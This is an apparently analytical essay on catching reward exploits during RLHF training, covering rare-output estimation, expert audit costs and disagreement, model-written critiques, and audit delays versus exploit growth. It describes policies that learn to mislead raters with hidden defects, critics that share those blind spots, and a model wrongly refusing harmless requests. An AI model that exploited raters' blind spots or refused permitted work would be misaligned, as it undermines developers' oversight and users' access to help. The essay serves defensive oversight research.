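When an output is too rare for either approach, the developer can make it more common and then correct for the increase. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formally define the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given property, over a given distribution of inputs, when ordinary sampling would almost certainly produce no examples.

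Their experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The rare event was a particular token ranking highest as the next token, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, then allowed each method about 65,000 runs. Two of the methods used importance sampling, which replaces the original input distribution p with a distribution q that favours the rare event. Each input that produces the event is then weighted by p/q. This is the same inverse-probability weighting as before, but applied to inputs the method generates instead of existing comparisons. Two other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated to the rare event without needing to find an input that caused it.

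Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton measured accuracy at a fixed budget and did not convert it into a number of samples saved. They note that importance sampling fails if the search cannot find any input that triggers the event, so they remain interested in extrapolation.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April 2026, applied importance sampling to whole answers from five safety-trained models: two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. The researchers made an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They calculated the vector from the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe examples. If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful answer 2,000 times as often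 as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000. To keep these ratios from becoming extreme, the researchers could blend the unsafe version with the original or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

They tested the method on 313 harmful requests, with another language model judging the answers. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. When the researchers had a language model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, the most dangerous paraphrase of one request raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A developer who wants the rate of harmful answers over a whole week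 therefore still has to sample many prompts.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) studies the same small models and single tokens as Wu and Hilton. Its method divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be divided into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with many internal activations of the model, keeps those that bring the target token closest to the top rank, makes altered copies of them, and repeats this until some activations rank the token first. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step.

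Their main results also compare accuracy, not samples saved, and the best method depended on how much each kind of error mattered. When overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally, the new method beat the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with the best on the two-layer model. When underestimates mattered much more, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about missing a serious exploit might prefer that bias. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Even the true values are uncertain for tokens this rare, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. Parulekar and Liu caution that nobody has tested their method on models of modern size, and that some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text.

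The methods in all three papers require an automatic way to recognise the bad output. This is trivial when the output is a single token, but recognising a harmful answer requires a judge, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* acknowledges that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways the judge does not detect. Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could turn "writes buggy code" into a formal test by asking GPT-4 whether a program contains bugs. For booking program B, that test would work only if the demonstration did not mislead GPT-4.

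Once an expert has found a calendar on which B fails, the developer can test thousands of sampled programs on that calendar to measure how often the policy makes the mistake. It can also use the failing programs as examples for steering. The developer has no such test or examples for an exploit that nobody has recognised, so experts have to find it by reviewing the policy's ordinary answers, including some that no signal has flagged.

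## What expert review costs and how often experts err

To find an exploit that no signal flags, a developer has to pay experts to read ordinary answers, most of which have nothing wrong with them. The cost depends on what the experts charge, how long each review takes and how many reviews the developer needs. The value of the reviews depends on how often the experts are right, and experts who judge the same answers often disagree.

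### Hourly pay

Developers hire many of their experts through marketplaces. The best documented is Mercor, a San Francisco company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In January 2026, Mercor claimed on its website that average pay was $86 an hour, according to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026). *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, later found an average of $111 there, while Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put it at about $125.

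Mercor's adverts offer doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150, though some specialists can earn more, according to Dagens PS. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. AI trainers of all kinds average about $31 an hour, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*.

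Advertised rates are a rough guide, because platforms pay very different amounts for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, found in December 2026 that the median rate in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. The developer also pays more than the expert receives. Contractors get 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, according to the investment research firm Sacra. If that share applied to every contractor, an expert earning $111 an hour would cost the developer $159 to $185. The estimates below use $170.

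### The price of an audit

Good measurements of expert time are harder to find than pay rates. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from professional work in 44 occupations, provides one. Experts with relevant experience ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work after seeing the request and its reference files. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The tasks would have taken a professional about seven hours, so most chatbot answers should be quicker to judge. But an hour is a reasonable estimate for an answer that someone has to test, such as the booking programs.

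The costs in the table include only the experts' pay. They assume that each review takes one hour and that there are enough random reviews to give experts who make no mistakes a 95% chance of finding an exploit.

| Field and hourly pay | 299 reviews (prevalence 1%) | 2,995 reviews (0.1%) | 29,956 reviews (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, $120 | $36,000 | $359,000 | $3.6 million |
| Physics, $170 | $51,000 | $509,000 | $5.1 million |
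| Medicine, $110 to $250 | $33,000 to $75,000 | $329,000 to $749,000 | $3.3 to $7.5 million |
| Law, $60 to $150 | $18,000 to $45,000 | $180,000 to $449,000 | $1.8 to $4.5 million |
| Civil rights law, $400 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million |

A developer that hired a mix of experts at $170 an hour, including the marketplace's share, would pay about the same as in the physics row. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms that recruit professionals for $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, with reviews shortened to 30 minutes, the three audits would cost about $15,000, $150,000 and $1.5 million.

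Expert errors raise the cost further. If experts have a sensitivity of 0.8, the middle audit needs 3,744 reviews instead of 2,995. In the earlier example, second experts rechecked 80 of the 200 coding pairs, which added 40% to the number of reviews. With both adjustments, a $509,000 audit costs about $891,000. A developer would have to pay this for every checkpoint it audited to the same standard.

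Ordinary labels are far cheaper than expert reviews. Lambert estimates that each human preference costs $1 to $10, so one $170 review costs as much as 17 to 170 labels. The audit for an exploit with a prevalence of 0.1% would cost about as much as the $500,000 labelling contract that he considers small. In the hypothetical week of 20,000 comparisons, the labels would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. Expert review of 350 of them, fewer than 2%, would cost about $60,000, which is between roughly a third of the labelling cost and three times that cost.

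GDPval used expert review on this scale. For its main results, three experts graded each of three answers per task from each model, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model over 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues call the process expensive and offer an automated grader as a cheaper, partial substitute. A developer auditing for exploits can save more by choosing what experts review. The screen described earlier, which made exploits 40 times as common in the flagged pool, reduced the number of reviews from 2,995 to 74. At $170 each, those 74 would cost about $12,600, although the developer would still need to pay for some random reviews outside the pool.

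### Shortages and delays

Developers cannot quickly get more qualified experts by spending more. According to Foody, AI laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. These experts can also earn money elsewhere. Dagens PS reports that a doctor who works for Mercor told Fast Company that the hourly pay matched his pay as a doctor. This suggests that a developer could not offer him much less.

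Recruiting takes time too. GDPval required experts to have at least four years of professional experience and a record of promotion and management responsibility, and then to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A developer who finds halfway through an audit that the work requires tax lawyers or pharmacists can't add them immediately.

Ten experts each working 40 hours a week could complete 299 one-hour reviews in about four days, but 2,995 would take seven and a half weeks and 29,956 nearly a year and a half. Some Mercor contractors work only ten hours a week, so finishing 2,995 reviews in one week could take 300 of them. Sacra reports that single projects can use more than 5,000 contractors, so a team of 300 is feasible for general work but would be much harder to assemble from one medical specialty. A larger team also needs more training to apply the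 same standard.

### How often experts agree

Agreement between experts is easier to measure than accuracy, because no one has to know the right answer. OpenAI measured it in an early project on summarising Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wanted to avoid the gap between researchers' and raters' judgements that had affected the summariser of Ziegler and colleagues. They trained raters on examples the researchers had judged themselves, kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and answered questions in a shared chat room.

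Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Both figures come from pairs of summaries by the same supervised model and exclude cases where either person had no preference. The later InstructGPT project reported no new figure for its researchers, but it compared two groups of contractors. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues designed the test partly to select people who were good at spotting harmful answers, so the unscreened group's higher agreement does not mean that they were better raters.

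How often experts agree depends heavily on which outputs they compare. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, in which one summary was written by a model and the other by a person. The researchers agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries were sampled from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. An audit of the current checkpoint contains pairs of this kind.

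If each comparison has one right answer, and two experts are each right with probability a and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)²

If experts do better than guessing, each expert's accuracy a is (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, where A is the rate at which two experts agree. An agreement rate of 80% implies that each expert is right 89% of the time, 73% implies 84%, and 65% implies 77%. These estimates are too high if experts make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes also count as agreement.

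When raters are usually right, even a modest expert error rate can make most of an expert's corrections wrong. Suppose raters are wrong on 10% of comparisons and an expert is independently wrong on 16%, as 73% agreement implies. The expert will overturn about 23% of the labels, and the rater will have been right in 63% of those cases. If the developer counts only labels that a second, equally accurate expert also overturns, the rater will have been right in only 25% of them, again assuming the experts err independently.

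The summarisation data gives some evidence that mistakes are independent. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts about 78% if everyone's mistakes are independent, so most of the disagreement behaves like ordinary noise. But most pairs in this data came from models that had been through little or no reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about exploits.

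More recent agreement rates are no higher, even with more qualified reviewers. GDPval's experts averaged 14 years' experience, wrote detailed justifications and agreed 71% of the time. For HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of conversations about health, doctors judged whether answers met specific criteria, such as advising emergency care when it was needed. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), pairs of doctors agreed 55% to 75% of the time. The dataset contains 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases, or about two per case. These rates are not directly comparable with those for summaries, because the tasks and the form of the judgments differ.

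*ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of doctors on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers, also describes agreement as substantial but uneven. Difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients should avoid a drug. Omissions like these would be effective exploits because hurried raters notice what an answer contains more easily than what it leaves out.

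Raw agreement is nearly useless for measuring how consistently experts identify rare exploits. Suppose two experts each flag 1% of comparisons as exploits and never flag the same one. They still agree on 98% of comparisons because both call those clean. *ClinConsensus* avoids this problem by using macro-F1, the average of separate 0-to-1 scores for each type of verdict. In this example, the scores are 0.99 for "clean" and 0 for "exploit", so macro-F1 is about 0.5. A developer should therefore report how often experts agree on the comparisons that at least one of them flagged.

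### Error or legitimate disagreement

Experts can disagree without either being wrong. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* quotes the benchmark's creators, who attribute disagreement partly to ambiguous criteria and conversations, and partly to differences in doctors' specialties, tolerance for risk and views on communication. A cautious emergency doctor and a family doctor may reasonably prefer different advice about a mild headache, but either would be wrong to prefer an answer that gives ten times the safe dose of a drug.

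It helps to check whether experts agree with their own earlier verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of scores that the same annotator gave to nearly identical material on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, about 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was about 36%. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems but 0 to a reworded version of much the same request.

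The researchers also looked for causes in 44 PRISM cases where an annotator gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. In 57% of these cases, they saw no plausible basis for a preference. In 32%, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot and weighed different considerations each time. In another 9%, the annotator appeared to have misunderstood or misread the task, and only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent scores, not to all annotations, and the causes are the researchers' interpretations.

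The annotators were not expert auditors, so the percentages do not apply to experts. But a developer can test experts the same way, by repeating pairs in their queues, preferably with the answers in the opposite order. If two experts each give the same verdicts on repeated pairs but disagree with each other, they probably have different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency tests cannot detect whether people understand a word such as "helpful" differently, so the developer also has to ask the experts what they meant.

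When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may have come from one person spotting a mistake that another had missed, and some from people giving way to a confident colleague. To tell these apart, the developer should record each expert's verdict before the discussion and ask anyone who changes it what evidence persuaded them.

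Evidence also makes it possible to define expert error. Booking program B fails on a specific calendar, so an expert who chose B made a mistake. If the experts disagree only about whether comments on every line are helpful, the pair has no right answer and shouldn't become a gold item. An audit for exploits can avoid many such disagreements by having experts judge whether an answer has a demonstrable defect that its presentation hides, instead of which answer is better.

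The developer can measure sensitivity, the share of exploits that experts recognise, by placing answers with known exploits in the experts' queue. If experts recognise about 80% of them, 62 answers are enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, at a cost of about $10,500. The estimate will probably be too high for new exploits, because experts may have heard about the known ones.

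### Errors in expert answer keys

Written answer keys show how often experts make mistakes even with plenty of time. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50.

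The 42% is a share of the whole benchmark, not just of suspicious items. But it counts problems with errors, which can include ambiguous questions whose final answers are correct. The problems are also meant to be near the limit of what mathematicians can solve, where mistakes are easy to make and few people are qualified to find them. For an expert, checking whether a booking program handles overlaps is much easier.

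Software developers screened the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified for quality before its release. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes a problem's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

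The 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed to solve. Faulty tests make models fail, so this selection favoured faulty problems. The audit found 82 of them, which puts the error rate for the full set at 16.4% if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound, and higher if any are not.

A developer can look for errors in its own gold set in a similar way, by rechecking the items that careful raters often get wrong. Some of these items have the wrong answer marked as right, and others contain an exploit that fools careful raters. Raters often fail both kinds, so a fresh expert has to tell them apart by judging each pair without seeing the marked answer. Deleting every item that most raters failed would remove the best tests of exploits along with the mistakes.

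### Help from model-written critiques

A language model can help experts by writing a critique that points to possible defects. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic based on GPT-4, partly on programs in which contractors had inserted bugs. For bugs that models had introduced themselves, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

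The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and the researchers warned that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer invented ones. This combination suits an audit, because an expert can run the program to check whether a reported bug is real. The results are weaker evidence about exploits that nobody has described. Contractors know about the bugs they insert, but a policy that has learned to mislead raters may produce defects that no contractor thought to insert. The 63% also measures how people judged the critiques, and a convincing critique can mislead them just as a convincing answer can.

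Later comparisons of models with experts cover other fields, but they measure grading more than the discovery of defects. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* notes that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on HealthBench about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Such averages can hide a complete failure on rare exploits. If an exploit occurs in 1% of comparisons and the model misses it every time, its overall agreement with experts falls by at most one percentage point.

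A critic model may miss the same exploits as human experts, and this is a particular risk when the critic and the policy come from the same base model or learned from the same raters. Developers often train both on human approval, so a feature that misleads people can be rewarded in the policy's answers and missed by the critic. Suppose experts working alone recognise an exploit in half of its cases, and a critic finds it in 60%. If they miss cases independently, together they find 80%. If the critic instead finds 90% of the cases experts catch and only 30% of the rest, it still finds 60% overall, but together they find only 65%.

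The critic can even make experts less likely to find problems, because an expert who reads "no problems found" may stop testing sooner. If the critic always misses an exploit with a prevalence of 1%, and its reports reduce the experts' sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.3, the number of reviews needed to find the exploit rises from 598 to 998.

Experts should therefore record a verdict before they see the critique. The developer can then count the defects that the critique added to the expert's list and the correct verdicts that the expert reversed after reading it. Using a critic from another developer may reduce shared blind spots, although models trained on similar text and preferences will still have some in common. The developer should also keep some reviews free of model assistance and enforce that rule, since it may otherwise pay $170 for the opinion of a model that the exploit has already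 fooled. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique the AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some of them doing so.

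## Whether refreshed checks can keep up with a changing policy

The policy can change while the developer waits for expert verdicts. If training continues during the four days that ten experts need for 299 reviews, their verdicts apply to a checkpoint that the developer has already replaced. Refreshed gold items are useful only if this delay is short compared with the time an exploit takes to spread.

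### How far training can spread an exploit

As in the booking example, training to the optimum multiplies an exploit's odds by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is its lead in reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose that 0.01% of the starting model's answers contain the exploit and that Δ/β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds by about 148, so the exploit ends up in about 1.5% of answers. Experts who recognise every case would need to review 29,956 answers from the starting model for a 95% chance of finding one, but only 204 from the trained policy. If Δ/β were 2, the exploit would end up in 0.07% of the trained policy's answers, and experts would need 4,056 reviews for the same chance. If Δ/β were 8, it would end up in 23% of answers, and they would need 12 reviews.

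A single large audit before training is a poor use of expert time, because the exploits most worth finding are the ones that training will make common, and those become easy to find later. But a developer who waits for the final checkpoint learns about them only after paying for the whole run, so the audits have to take place during training.

The formula assumes that the exploit always earns the same lead, that the reward model stays fixed and that training reaches its optimum, though real runs usually stop well short of that optimum. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, report a β of 0.005 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat. They also whitened the reward scores, which usually means rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1. With that β, a lead of only 0.1 would make Δ/β equal 20, and the optimal policy would use the exploit in practically every answer. The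 penalty therefore put almost no limit on how often the policy could use an exploit, so the length of training mattered more. Each run with PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm, lasted 200 to 400 iterations.

The penalty's effect also depends on which model it is measured from. A penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model limits the total spread of an exploit. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that developers who train in rounds can measure the penalty from the previous round's policy instead. Each round then multiplies the exploit's odds again. With Δ/β at 0.69, the odds double every round, and an exploit goes from 0.01% to 45% of answers in 13 rounds. Meta began each new version of Llama 2-Chat from the base model. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found this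 kind of restart the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that an exploit's prevalence doubles each round and that perfect experts review 200 random answers per round. When prevalence reaches p, they have reviewed 200 answers at p, 200 at half of p, 200 at a quarter of p, and so on. The expected number of detections so far is

200 × (p + p/2 + p/4 + …) = 400p

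A 95% chance of at least one detection requires about three expected detections, which corresponds to a prevalence p of about 0.75%. If the developer acts on the audit result three rounds later, prevalence has doubled three more times, to about 6%.

The 0.75% figure is based on smooth growth, whereas prevalence jumps between rounds. An exploit that starts at 0.01% reaches 0.64% in the seventh round, when the chance that experts have found it is 92%, and 1.28% in the eighth, when the chance is 99%. The starting prevalence hardly affects how common an exploit is when experts find it. An exploit that starts at one in a million reaches 0.75% about seven rounds later than one that starts at 0.01%.

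For other values, let n be the number of reviews per round, s the experts' sensitivity and g the factor by which the odds grow each round. Then

prevalence at detection ≈ 3(1 − 1/g) / (ns)

and a delay of d rounds multiplies the odds by a further g^d. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Prevalence at detection | Prevalence when the developer acts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reviews a round, odds double, perfect experts, three rounds' delay | 0.75% | 6% |
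| 1,600 reviews a round | 0.09% | 0.75% |
| One round's delay | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 | 1.5% | 11% |
| Three detections needed, not one | 1.6% | 11% |
| Odds grow by 41% a round | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| Odds quadruple each round | 1.1% | 42% |

The growth rate matters most because it affects every round of the delay, and it is also the number developers know least about. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides one measurement. It describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the researchers hid emojis from the reward model to stop it rewarding them. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response in 120 training steps, because the policy imitated emojis from earlier in the conversation. Emoji use is harmless and easy to count, so it is only a rough guide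 to how fast exploits grow, but the result shows that a habit can double within a single round.

Steady growth is a simplification too. The policy learns only from answers it samples, so a very rare exploit might stay rare for many rounds and then spread quickly after a few high scores. If it jumped from 0.01% to 5% in one round, 200 reviews would almost certainly catch it in that round, but it would still grow for three more rounds because of the delay. Conversely, a fixed starting point for the penalty can stop growth before the verdict arrives. With Δ/β at 5, the exploit would never exceed 1.5%, however late the verdict came.

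### How quickly preference data goes out of date

Nobody appears to have published how quickly a gold set becomes outdated, but Nie and colleagues measured something similar. They trained a series of reward models, each on all the comparisons available by a certain date, and tested every model on every batch. Annotators produced the static data by judging the last response in an existing conversation, and the interactive data by chatting with a character and judging its responses turn by turn. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the annotators' choices.

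| Latest batch in training | Static, same batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, same batch | Interactive, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

Guessing would score 50%, so most of what a reward model had learned was useless on interactive data a month later. Retraining seemed to fix this. For example, accuracy on the December static batch rose from 61.9% to 74.2% once the training data included it.

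These figures probably overstate the effect of the changing policy. The paper does not say whether the researchers set aside comparisons from each batch for testing. If they tested a model on comparisons it had trained on, some of the difference between 72% and 57% is due to memorisation. The pattern across batches makes this plausible. Accuracy fell at once and then stayed level, with the September model doing no worse on the December static batch (57.5%) than on the October one, whereas gradual drift in the policy should have produced a gradual decline. In a separate experiment that did keep training and test data apart, reward models predicted a single annotator's choice only 59% to 62% of the time, but those comparisons came from a different sample.

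During these months, Meta also added image generation, sampled new conversations from its users, and changed some of the questions it asked annotators, so the batches differed in more than the policy. Reward models also go stale differently from gold sets. A stale reward model makes wrong predictions, whereas a stale gold item still has the right answer but tests for a mistake that no longer matters much. The warning that last month's comparisons may be a poor guide to this month's still applies to gold sets.

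Nie and colleagues also report that, for version 12, the reward model predicted the new policy would beat the old one in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% of those based on internal test conversations. When Meta tested the new version on users for a week, a measure of engagement per active user fell by 2.9% (95% interval, 0.2% to 5.6%). The researchers concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model and decided to keep predicted win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

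There is little evidence for that particular limit. Versions 11 and 14 had predicted win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, but both increased engagement by more than 10% on the same measure. Version 12 differed from them more clearly in the gap between its two predictions, which the researchers also treat as a warning sign. A ceiling on win rates would only loosely limit exploits anyway. Suppose an exploit wins 70% of comparisons against answers without it. If it spread from no answers to half of them in one release and nothing else changed, the predicted win rate would be 60%. Engagement is also a doubtful standard, since flattery could raise it without improving the answers.

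Older projects responded to drift by collecting new comparisons often. Touvron and colleagues gathered 14 weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat, the last containing almost 250,000 comparisons. They warn that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly unless developers train it on answers from the latest policy, but they give no measurement. They set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Doing the same in the later project would have answered the question about memorisation. For Llama 3, Meta went through six rounds, training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but relying mainly on recent batches to update the policy directly.

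As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators also rated more pairs as negligibly different and fewer as significantly different. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better answers, although they were also asking annotators for harder prompts. The helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the significant preferences but only 54.7% of the negligible ones. A gold set of pairs with very clear preferences would have resembled the live queue less each week, even if the pairs had been new.

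Releases can be far enough apart for a modest audit. After launching its character model publicly, Meta released new versions 19 to 41 days apart. Ten full-time experts could complete about 1,100 to 2,300 one-hour reviews between releases. That is more than enough to find an exploit with a prevalence of 1%, but short of the 2,995 reviews needed to find one with a prevalence of 0.1%.

Correcting a problem adds to the delay after it is found. Between versions 4 and 5 of the character model, the share of harmless internal requests that it wrongly refused rose from 17% to 29%. Meta's annotators were already looking for false refusals, and the failure had its own measure, but the rate did not fall below 17% until version 10, 15 weeks later. A developer who uses the delay model should therefore count the rounds until a correction works, not just until the experts report.

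### Whether new comparisons are enough

Frequently retraining the reward model is meant to stop the policy from exploiting an outdated one. With a fixed reward model, the policy's answers usually improve by human standards for a while and then often get worse, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). More data from the starting model would not necessarily prevent this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model that can only approximate people's preferences is fitted to the kinds of answers in its training data. Once the policy produces different answers, a different fit would be better, and even unlimited old data would not be enough to find it.

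Studies of retraining disagree about how much it helps. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, overoptimisation shrank with each round of retraining, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Gauthier and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that ordinary iterative training can enter a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the results reinforces those blind spots.

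Their analysis starts from the fact that the policy's answers affect the next reward model. A policy that took this into account would not simply maximise its current score, r. When the reward model learns by minimising squared error, their expression for what it would maximise works out as

r + (U − r) × w

Here U is the answer's true value, which serves as its label in retraining, and w measures how strongly retraining on this answer would move the scores of the policy's answers in general. If the current score r is too high, U − r is negative. Producing the answer would then lead to a correction that lowers future scores, so a far-sighted policy would produce it less often as long as w is positive. Standard training ignores the second term, so the policy keeps exploiting the error until a correction arrives. Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty that restores the term, and report that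 it prevented the collapse in a language model with about a billion parameters. In their smaller experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values.

The optimistic simulations and the pessimistic theory both assume correct labels, which come from a large "gold" reward model in the simulations and from the true value in the theory. This assumption fails when raters are fooled. If U is the raters' approval, the reward model will learn to predict it, U − r will shrink to zero, and neither retraining nor the proposed penalty will discourage the exploit. Detecting the raters' mistakes requires better verdicts, because collecting new answers only keeps the reward model up to date with the raters' choices.

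### Speeding up the audit or slowing down the policy

More reviews and faster verdicts can each lower the prevalence at which the developer acts. In the delay model, the odds double each round, so doubling the number of reviews has the same effect as getting verdicts one round sooner. Making up for a three-round delay therefore takes eight times as many reviews. At $170 per review, that would raise the cost from $34,000 to $272,000 a round.

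Developers can often speed up an audit without raising total pay by using more experts. Ten experts need two and a half working days for 200 one-hour reviews, while 40 could finish in five hours. One PPO iteration on the largest Llama 2-Chat model took about 330 seconds, so a whole run lasted between 18 and 37 hours. Such a run could end before ten experts finished their reviews. Forty experts could report on an early checkpoint while the developer still had time to adjust the training, provided that 40 people with the right expertise were available at short notice.

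Using smaller rounds to slow the policy down works best if each round still takes as long as before. Suppose the developer halves the size of each round, so that the odds grow by 41% per round instead of doubling, and still does 200 reviews per round. If the rounds also take half as long, the verdicts arrive six rounds late instead of three, and the odds still grow eightfold during the delay. Prevalence reaches about 3.4% instead of 6%, but only because the developer does twice as many reviews in the same period. If each smaller round lasts as long as a full-sized one did, prevalence reaches only 1.2%, but the training takes twice as long.

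A developer can also limit how far the policy moves between audits. If K is the KL divergence of the new checkpoint from the last audited one, an exploit with an old prevalence of p can have a new prevalence q only if

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

This holds whatever the reward model has learned, because any change in the exploit's prevalence counts toward the permitted divergence. Starting from 0.01%, an exploit can reach at most about 0.4% if K is 0.01, 2.3% if K is 0.1, and 16% if K is 1. These are worst cases in which the exploit accounts for the entire change. The developer can estimate K from sampled answers without expert time, and stop training when K reaches the limit. But the limit restricts useful changes equally, and it does not measure how common the exploit was at the last audit. An exploit that experts missed at 1% could reach 8% if K is 0.1.

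The most reliable remedy is to pause training until the verdicts arrive. In the model, this removes the delay, so the developer acts when prevalence is 0.75%. Developers who collect data in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended, can pause between batches. For a run like Llama 2-Chat's, though, the two and a half working days that ten experts need would be longer than the training itself. Pausing also helps only if the audit finds the exploit.

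A developer that cannot pause training can still limit the release. Meta typically tried new versions of its character model on 10% of users for a week. This limits how many people receive answers that use the exploit before someone has checked them, but it does not slow the exploit's growth in training.

### When the developer can afford to be late

In a post on *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that developers can rely on continued training to correct a model's mistakes when no small group of decisions matters much. The model may behave badly for a while on new kinds of input, but the developer keeps collecting data on what it actually does and retrains it, so nobody has to anticipate every failure. The total harm stays small as long as little can go wrong before each correction.

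He expresses this as a limit on how much worse the system does than an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, and k the number of decisions before training can take account of new data. The goal is to keep the total shortfall within

O(ρk√T)

where O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. To see what this implies, count each week's answers as one decision and ignore the constant. If the developer retrains every week, k is 1, and after 100 weeks the shortfall is at most ten times the worst harm that a single week could do. With a four-week lag, it is 40 times. The average shortfall per week keeps falling as √T grows more slowly than T, but a longer lag raises it in direct proportion.

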